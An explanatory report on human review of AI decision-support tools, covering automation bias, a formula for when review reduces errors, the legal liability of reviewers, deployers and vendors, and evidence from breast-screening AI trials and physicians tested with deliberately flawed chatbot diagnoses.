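# Human review of AI decision-support tools: when it catches errors and when its failure leads to legal liability

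## Decision-support tools, human review and who can be held liable

A decision-support tool is software that scores, ranks, predicts or recommends but leaves the decision to a person or an organisation. Hospitals use such tools to read scans, welfare offices to sort claims, police forces to estimate who will reoffend, and employers to rank applicants. Some tools use machine learning, and others apply a short list of fixed rules. As a safeguard, many require a person to review the output before anyone acts on it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk.

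Human review works as a safeguard only if the reviewer notices when the tool is wrong and then changes the result. If nobody does, and the error harms someone, a court or regulator may have to decide who is liable. That could be the person who approved the output, the organisation that deployed the tool or the company that supplied it.

### Terms

In a *human-in-the-loop* arrangement, a person must review or approve a tool's output before it takes effect. For instance, software may draft a letter refusing housing benefit, but a caseworker must approve the letter before it goes out.

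*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a tool's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms alongside software suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced readers in this study rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. A tool that was wrong this often would be unlikely to reach a clinic, so these figures show how much a wrong suggestion affects readers, not how often they make errors in ordinary practice.

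*Over-reliance* means following the tool when it is wrong, as when a bank clerk turns away a sound borrower because of a faulty score. *Under-reliance* means overruling the tool when it is right. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

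*Rubber-stamping* means approving a tool's outputs without examining the case or without the power to change the result. An example is a manager who approves two hundred flagged claims in one morning without opening any of the files.

Experimenters usually measure automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated advice, by counting the times people do so. Kahn and colleagues had people classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, showed them a recommendation, and let them change their answer. University-educated members of the public aged 25 or under followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the trials analysed. Cadets at the West Point military academy were less prone to automation bias. These were errors of *commission*, in which a person acts on bad guidance. Errors of *omission*, in which a person does nothing because the tool raised no alert, are harder to detect because there is no wrong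 recommendation to find.

### The arithmetic of review

Three numbers determine whether review reduces errors. Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Some of the tool's mistakes slip past the reviewer, which contributes e(1 − d). The reviewer also spoils some outputs that were fine, which contributes (1 − e)f. The final error rate is therefore

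e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

and review helps only if e·d exceeds (1 − e)·f. The table works through three cases, counted per 1,000 outputs.

| Tool and reviewer | Tool's errors | Corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 5%, d = 60%, f = 2% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 (3.9%) |
| e = 5%, d = 60%, f = 4% | 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 (5.8%) |
| e = 1%, d = 60%, f = 2% | 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 (2.4%) |

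With a tool that errs 5% of the time, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors lowers the error rate as long as *f* stays below about 3.2%. In the last row, the reviewer is as skilled as in the first row and the tool is five times better, yet review more than doubles the error rate, from 1% to about 2.4%. This is because every 1,000 outputs include only ten errors to catch and 990 correct outputs that the reviewer could spoil. To break even, the reviewer would have to bring *f* down to 0.6%.

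In other words, review helps when more than half of the reviewer's changes are right. In the first row, 30 of the reviewer's 49 changes are right; in the last, 6 of 26 are. The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is therefore of little use on its own. Spanish police use software called VioGén to judge how much danger a victim of domestic violence faces. According to an external audit, officers departed from its advice only 5% of the time. Those overrides would be ideal if they fell on exactly the cases VioGén got wrong, but useless if it had got them right. To measure *d*, an organisation needs cases whose answers it already knows, which is the reason for seeding errors among the outputs.

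The formula gives all errors equal weight, but they seldom do equal harm. A missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary second scan, so a hospital might reasonably accept a review that adds false alarms if it also removes a few misses. It would then weight each term by the harm that kind of error causes.

*d* and *f* are also not independent of each other. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory, the psychology of spotting faint signals in noise, to separate a reviewer's sensitivity (how well the person tells wrong outputs from right ones) from response bias (how readily the person objects). A reviewer who only becomes more suspicious raises both *d* and *f*. Raising *d* without also raising *f* requires better sensitivity, which a memo telling staff to be vigilant does not provide.

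Worse, *d* tends to fall as the tool improves, because people who rarely see a failure stop looking for one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The 60% in the last row of the table may well be generous.

Checking also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) presents a formal model of when that time is worth spending. If an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair, and 600 to clean up if it escapes, checking saves time only when the tool errs in more than about 0.85% of drafts. To be 95% confident that a tool's error rate is below this threshold, someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. The model assumes that a checker never spoils a correct draft, so the threshold would be higher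 for real reviewers.

### What a reviewer needs

The value of *d* depends not only on the reviewer but largely on how the deployer, the organisation that uses the tool in its own decisions, arranges the work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold: the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. In an office or a clinic, this means the reviewer needs time, competence, information the tool lacks, authority to overrule it, and freedom from punishment for doing so.

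A reviewer with no information beyond the tool's output can do little except agree with it, and so approves the tool's errors. Sometimes no other information is available. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes software that finds tumours from pixel patterns too subtle for humans to see, so a clinician cannot verify the finding by eye. A common remedy is to show the reviewer an explanation of the output, but this can make decisions worse. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Their accuracy dropped significantly when wrong recommendations came with limited but easily readable explanations.

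Reviewers who lack time accept the AI's output by default. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave domain experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work.

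Time pressure may also make mistakes worse without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI predictions. In about 7% of cases, the experts abandoned a correct judgment after bad AI advice. This was no more frequent under a time limit, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. The study covers one task in one specialty, and the AI still improved performance overall.

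Besides knowing the subject, competent reviewers must understand what the tool's output means and where the tool tends to fail. Otherwise they defer to its apparent expertise. The EDPS reports that judges and police officers in the Basque Country received risk scores for severe partner violence, often without enough training to interpret them, and in some instances followed them uncritically. Experience also helps. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI.

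Reviewers who lack the authority to reject a tool's output end up rubber-stamping it, however able they are. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help each received. Advisers could formally override the category, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

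The last condition concerns what happens to a reviewer who objects. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally required to validate the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. Errors can get through this way without any manager ordering staff to ignore them. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that deferring to the system becomes the rational choice in such workplaces, because questioning it harms the employee more than it helps them.

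The five conditions do not cover what the reviewer is trying to achieve. The EDPS also describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with advice from an AI designed to reduce bias and others with advice from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

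### Designs that leave the person almost nothing to decide

Some arrangements limit the reviewer's influence before the review begins. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) defines this limit precisely using the *oracle machine*, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that pauses at certain points, sends a question to an outside source, in this case the human reviewer, and continues with the answer. A question counts as a *real query* only if different answers can lead to different final outputs. The reviewer can always stop the program, but stopping does not count as an output.

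The designs can then be sorted by how many real queries the program puts to the person. In *trivial monitoring* there are none, so the output depends only on the input, and the person can let it through or halt it. In an *endpoint action* there is exactly one query, at the end, and the person's answer is the result. In *involved interaction* there is more than one, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and the person's answers steer what the program does next. Mathematically, these correspond to a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction, respectively.

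A route planner shows the difference. In trivial monitoring, the driver enters a destination, receives one route, and takes it or ignores it. In an endpoint action, the driver chooses from several routes, labelled fastest or most fuel-efficient. In an involved interaction, the driver types "I want to visit my sibling" and answers questions about dates and luggage, and the planner may recommend taking the train.

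A caseworker who can only approve or block a computed benefit amount may spot an error but cannot enter the right figure, and a blocked case still needs a decision. Chiodo and colleagues also describe designs that appear to give the reviewer a larger role than they do. A system can ask the reviewer for something it could have computed itself, or collect a considered judgment and then ignore it in the remaining steps. The formal classes of human involvement also do not account for human limits. Twenty yes-or-no questions are computationally equivalent to one choice among 2^20 options, just over a million, but nobody can review a list that long.

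The classification describes how much power a design gives people, but not whether they use it. A doctor who is free to rewrite a recommendation may still sign it unread. More involvement can also complicate a later court case, because once a person and a machine have passed a case back and forth many times, it is hard to establish whose contribution produced the error. A single approval at the end is easier to trace, which also makes it easier to blame the person who gave it.

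### Who can be held liable, and by what route

The *individual user* is the caseworker, doctor, lawyer or officer who reads the output and acts on it. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the tool in its own decisions, and the *vendor* is the company that builds or supplies it. In common-law countries an employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, so a claim over a careless review is usually brought against the deployer, which is also better able to pay. Claims against the vendor are harder to make, because it often has no contract with the injured person and can argue that someone else made the decision.

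Negligence is the most general route to liability. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused harm. American courts sometimes decide what care was reasonable by using the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge. Under this formula, a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its gravity (B < P × L). In the first row of the table, review removes a net 11 errors per 1,000 outputs. If each error costs $1,000, checking one output is worth $11, and a deployer that skipped an $8 check would look careless. In the second row, review adds more errors than it removes, so the check has negative value.

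Htin objects that B has no clear value for opaque systems, because no amount of effort lets clinicians verify what they cannot see, and that courts may then reason backwards from the accident. Htin proposes holding a deployer negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the work around human abilities. Htin would also presume the developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard. Neither proposal is settled law, though Htin notes that the EU's Product Liability Directive contains a related presumption for cases where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove how a system caused the damage.

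The other routes are narrower:

- Contract claims rest on a promise. A customer may argue that the deployer promised a professional's judgment and delivered a program's, and the deployer may in turn sue the vendor on a warranty, unless the licence excludes it.
- Discrimination law forbids treating people worse because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. In many jurisdictions it also reaches neutral-looking practices that burden one group more heavily without adequate justification, and there the claimant need not prove intent.
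- Data protection law in Europe restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, so a deployer's position can turn on whether a human took a meaningful part.
- Constitutional claims run mainly against government. In the United States a person may allege that an agency withdrew a benefit without due process, or that police made an arrest without probable cause; immunity rules protect many officials from paying damages.
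- Professional discipline needs no injured claimant. A court can sanction a lawyer, and a licensing board a doctor, for breach of a personal duty of competence, whichever tool produced the mistake.

Many disputes never reach a ruling. A settlement fixes what one side will do or pay, and usually establishes nothing about fault.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for an automated system's failure can fall on a human who had limited control over the system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system instead, because the nearest human operator takes the moral and legal blame.

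One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and within two weeks a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on human error in a headline. Elish accepts that the operators made matters worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, and the substitute reading they relied on was wrong. Management had also left a recurring fault in the pipes unrepaired for weeks.

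In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while driving itself with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. Chiodo and colleagues classify this set-up as trivial monitoring and reconstruct the timing from the federal accident report. The system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, misclassified her for the next four seconds, and first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before the collision, which is about human reaction time. The employee had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. Prosecutors charged the employee with negligent homicide, and no one else faced criminal liability. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

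*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those with a meaningful choice.

The crumple zone idea can excuse too much. It should not protect a reviewer who had the file, the time and the authority, but signed without looking. Except in cases of malice or serious negligence, Chiodo and colleagues oppose holding the reviewer solely liable. They suggest that courts look to British asbestos litigation, where workers had developed mesothelioma after jobs with several employers and nobody could tell whose fibres had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Within months, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma and made every responsible employer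 liable for the whole sum.

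## Breast-cancer screening: radiologists reading with AI

Some of the best evidence that people can work well with an AI tool comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, looks separately at tasks that involve spotting something in an image. Among these tasks, the evidence that AI helps is strongest for breast screening and colonoscopy, and researchers have run randomised trials in both.

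### The Swedish trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. Double reading finds more cancers than single reading, but it takes a lot of time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Both readers still miss some cancers. A cancer diagnosed between screenings is called an *interval cancer*, and it generally has a worse prognosis than one found at screening.

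The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether radiologists using AI could skip many second readings without missing more cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

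Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's interim analysis. The commercial software Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also labelled roughly the 1% of examinations with the highest risk as "extra high risk", and the researchers told radiologists to recall the women concerned for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

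Readers saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas on the image, but readers were supposed to finish their own reading before switching the marks on. Radiologists made the final decision to recall a woman, whatever the score. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence them, because readers should raise fewer false alarms when they know that cancer is unlikely and miss fewer cancers when they know that it is likely.

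Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) published the counts for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. After two years of follow-up, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| Result | With AI support | Standard double reading |
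|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The interim analysis of the first 80,000 women found a 44% reduction in reading workload, which the full count confirmed. Lång and colleagues estimated that the interim reduction equalled 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 examinations an hour.

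Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial's main test was for non-inferiority, which required ruling out an increase of more than 20%, and AI support passed by a small margin.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, so the gain comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Of these, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. However, most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and none of the increase was in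 low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless.

### Why the radiologists' review works

MASAI compared radiologists who had AI support with radiologists who did not. The trial had no group in which the software alone decided whom to recall, so its results cannot be used to calculate *d* in the review formula, the share of the tool's errors that reviewers correct. In the interim analysis, the software labelled 490 examinations as extra high risk, its strongest warning. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have added 301 women to the 861 recalled in the AI group, an increase of 35%.

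Some of those 301 women may have had cancer. In earlier retrospective studies using the same version of the software, 45% of interval cancers came from examinations that scored 10. But the readers did judge the warnings for themselves. They rejected three in five of the strongest ones, despite a standing instruction to accept nearly all of them.

They could do this because the image is evidence they can check independently of the software. When the software circles a spot, a radiologist can examine it. In one examination, the software circled a small mass with spiky edges, and the woman turned out to have a 5-millimetre invasive cancer. A caseworker who receives a fraud score with no file attached has no similar evidence to examine.

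The task is also narrow, since each reading ends in a recall or an all-clear. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis and a treatment plan has far more to check. The readers were also experienced. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience, and the researchers let only those with more than two years read alone.

Finally, radiologists find out whether they were right. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and a cancer registry eventually records most missed cancers. AI support increased cancer detection by 20% in the interim analysis and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned from the results of the women they recalled. But radiologists learn of a false alarm when the woman returns for tests, while a missed cancer may take two years to appear.

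All the reading took place at one Swedish unit, with one make of mammography machine and one AI system. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, includes some support from elsewhere: a Korean study called AI-STREAM, in which one radiologist reads each mammogram. AI support raised cancer detection by 13.8% in that study, with no significant change in recalls. Neither result establishes what will happen after years of routine use. Lång and colleagues warn that if the software proves safe, radiologists may come to over-rely on it.

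### When the software is wrong

The 2023 laboratory experiment with deliberately wrong suggestions, described earlier, gave much worse results. According to *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, the radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings, and were shown a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. They rated ten mammograms with correct suggestions first, then the 40 that included the 12 with wrong suggestions. The table gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a 2023 release by the Radiological Society of North America.

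| Experience | Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misrated over half the mammograms.

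These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers made up the suggestions, and ten correct ones in a row had given the radiologists reason to trust them. The radiologists also had suggestions throughout, so nobody knows how they would have rated the same 12 mammograms unaided. A wrong BI-RADS category also does not always mean a wrong decision about whether to recall the patient.

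A newer experiment avoids several of these problems. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested readers on real mistakes made by commercial software. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and read them again with it six weeks later. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the software was wrong in 28 of them. It had missed a cancer in 14 cases, and on these the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

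In the other 14, the software had raised a false alarm, and the readers' median specificity improved from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on a radiology news site, describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when reading unaided, but only two did when the screen showed three false AI marks. Readers could examine a mark and dismiss it, but they seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance, which leads to errors of omission. The eye-tracking results are consistent with this, since readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second than before on cancers the software had missed.

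This kind of error is a concern in the Swedish design because, when the AI gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the scan, knowing the score and seeing no marks. In the interim analysis, about three-quarters of the AI group scored 7 or below, and radiologists found only six cancers among these 30,464 women. It is hard to stay alert when only about one woman in 5,000 is found to have cancer. The interval-cancer results suggest, reassuringly, that any such misses did not outweigh the extra cancers found elsewhere.

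Hiding the AI's recommendation until radiologists had read the image themselves did little to protect them from wrong advice in one small experiment. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw the altered advice first, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they saw it after an initial reading, they changed a correct answer to match it in 33.9%. Showing them which parts of the image had driven the recommendation roughly halved both rates, to about 17%, according to the research listing Human-AI Coevolution. The experiment had only six radiologists, and this last result runs against the antidepressant study described earlier, in which readable explanations made wrong advice more harmful. The results may differ because a radiologist can check a highlighted area against the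 image.

Radiologists also ignore good advice from AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of about 55,000 women in Stockholm, AI read mammograms independently alongside two radiologists. The trade publication DOTmed reports that clinicians recalled 14.2% of the women flagged only by a radiologist, but 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers were concerned that radiologists agreed with the software too often when it was wrong and too seldom when it was right.

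### Do people and AI beat the better of the two?

A radiologist with AI may do better than one without it and still do worse than the AI alone. To find out how often this happens across many kinds of work, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They report the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

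On average, people and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever was better alone by 0.23. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. It also did worse, on average, than the better of the two in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a reviewer usually does.

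In one of the pooled experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying photographs of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better without them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review will add less and less to the accuracy of a tool that overtakes its reviewers.

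The same researchers have since repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, this time using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People and AI together again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, although this is a correlation. MASAI divided the work in a similar way, with software sorting the examinations and radiologists deciding on recalls.

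These averages may also understate how well people work with AI in workplaces like a screening clinic. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, and participants did not learn whether they had been right. Only ten papers included such feedback. Among experiments that showed participants explanations of the AI's output, those with feedback averaged a gain of 0.30 over the better of the human or the AI alone, while those without it averaged a loss of 0.31. The gain is uncertain, and feedback may not have caused the difference, because the comparison is between different experiments.

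For breast screening itself, ScreenTrustCAD allows a rough comparison of AI with and without a radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives its detection rates relative to two radiologists as 1.04 for one radiologist plus AI and 0.98 for AI alone. The radiologist may therefore have found a few cancers that AI alone would have missed. But the confidence intervals overlap, and detection rates don't count false alarms, which the Swedish radiologists spent much of their effort removing.

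### Malpractice: following the software and overruling it

Malpractice is negligence by a professional, and a missed cancer is not enough to prove it. The radiologist must have fallen below the *standard of care*, which is what a reasonably competent radiologist would have done with the same images and information. Lång and colleagues report that 20% to 30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram when researchers look back at it. A claim over one of these cancers is stronger than one over a cancer that few radiologists would have spotted.

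Expert witnesses usually tell the jury what a competent radiologist would have done. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists navigate perilous malpractice trends* describes an ordinary malpractice suit in Pennsylvania over a chest tumour that a radiologist did not report on a 2017 scan. The patient's case depended on the jury accepting the testimony of the patient's expert.

Reading with AI exposes the radiologist to legal liability in two ways. A radiologist who follows a wrong all-clear is still responsible for the reading, because a competent colleague might have seen the cancer on the image. If the radiologist overrules a correct warning, the patient's lawyer can show the jury that the software flagged the cancer. Even good reviewers cannot avoid the second risk. The Swedish radiologists kept false alarms down partly by clearing 301 women whom the software had labelled extra high risk. If any of those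 women later developed cancer, the warning would be on record.

A 2025 experiment by Bernstein, Baird and colleagues examined how jurors might react. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that the researchers gave more than 1,300 members of the public two hypothetical lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. Participants read one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rate.

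In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. That share fell only to half when the AI had also missed the bleed, but rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. Participants sided with the patient less often when they were told the AI's error rates. For example, when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed and participants learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong, the share fell to a third. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to assume AI gets everything right until someone tells them otherwise.

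The same group then tested whether the order of a radiologist's work affects how people judge a missed diagnosis. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after the warning.

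A hospital could adopt the two-reading routine for that reason alone. Whether patients would gain much is less clear, because radiologists in the experiment with shifted recommendations erred about as often when the AI's advice came second. Baird also sees harm in the fear of contradicting the software. Radiologists who expect juries to punish disagreement will order more follow-up tests, which will make patients anxious and leave them to pay part of the bill.

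Written scenarios are a weak substitute for a trial, where each side has lawyers and experts. But as of December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a radiologist was negligent in following or overruling an AI system. According to Penn State, such rulings are scarce because most malpractice claims settle out of court and out of the public record, and those that go to court take years.

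## Physicians given wrong advice by a chatbot

A physician who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis gets several paragraphs of confident prose and has to work through the case again to check them. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that such fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. Two randomised trials by a team in Pakistan show how physicians with time and training deal with a chatbot's mistakes.

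### Errors in half the cases

Qazi and colleagues ran their first trial between June and August 2025 and described it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later published in NEJM AI. The 44 participating physicians had completed 20 hours of training in large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The training covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

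Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult advice from GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, or ignore it and use ordinary medical references. Half the physicians were offered unaltered, error-free advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. According to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, these errors had to be subtle and clinically significant, but identifiable by a trained doctor.

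Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had seen. They assessed the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms), the evidence for and against each condition, and the proposed next steps. They also recorded whether the participant's top diagnosis was right.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
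|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −11.6 points | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −14.4 points | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The raw difference is one group's average minus the other's. The adjusted difference comes from a statistical model that also accounts for other influences on the scores, possibly including a physician's experience. Random assignment balances such influences on average, but with only 22 physicians in each group some imbalance is likely. The adjusted gap in reasoning scores is 2.4 points wider than the raw one, which implies that the group given flawed advice would have scored slightly higher than the other group if both had received the same advice.

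Both differences average over all six cases, including the three with sound advice, so the effect of a wrong answer was probably about twice as large. If the physicians who received flawed advice matched the other group's 90.5% diagnostic accuracy on the three cases with sound advice, their accuracy on the three with flawed advice was about 62%. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, those who read wrong advice reached the right diagnosis only about half the time. These rough estimates suggest that the physicians corrected far fewer of the errors than a hospital would want from its final check.

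The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with a partly wrong chatbot did worse than they would have done alone. It also had no untrained group. The 20 hours of training may have helped, but the physicians were clearly still susceptible to the chatbot's errors.

### A warning from three other models

The same team then tested whether a warning signal would make physicians more careful with bad advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time the advice contained errors in three cases for all the physicians, and only half of them received the warning signal.

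The signal had two parts. The first was a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, to give physicians a realistic idea of how much to trust it. For the second, three language models from different families rated the accuracy of the advice in each case, and the physician saw the average as a number and a traffic-light colour. Physicians who saw the signal scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

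The interval includes both a trivial benefit and one large enough to offset most of the harm in the 2025 trial. Because the physicians saw both parts together, nobody can tell whether the benchmark figure contributed anything.

The traffic light may also work less well on a chatbot's own mistakes than on errors that researchers plant in correct answers. Other models have a good chance of detecting planted errors, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes as the chatbot and show a green light. If three other models can reliably detect an error, a hospital could use them to correct the advice before a physician sees it.

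Both trials were small and used only written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on chatbots and diagnosis comes from fixed texts like these, although physicians in a clinic gather information as they go. Physicians working from a written case also lack their main advantage, which is having met the patient.

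The chatbot was also wrong far more often than normal. The table below applies the estimated effects to a chatbot that is wrong in one case in 20, assuming that physicians react to each error in the same way.

| Effect | On each flawed case | Overall, half the cases flawed | Overall, 5% of cases flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice (top diagnosis correct) | −28.8 points | −14.4 points | −1.4 points |
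| Warning signal (reasoning score) | +15.2 points | +7.6 points | +0.8 points |

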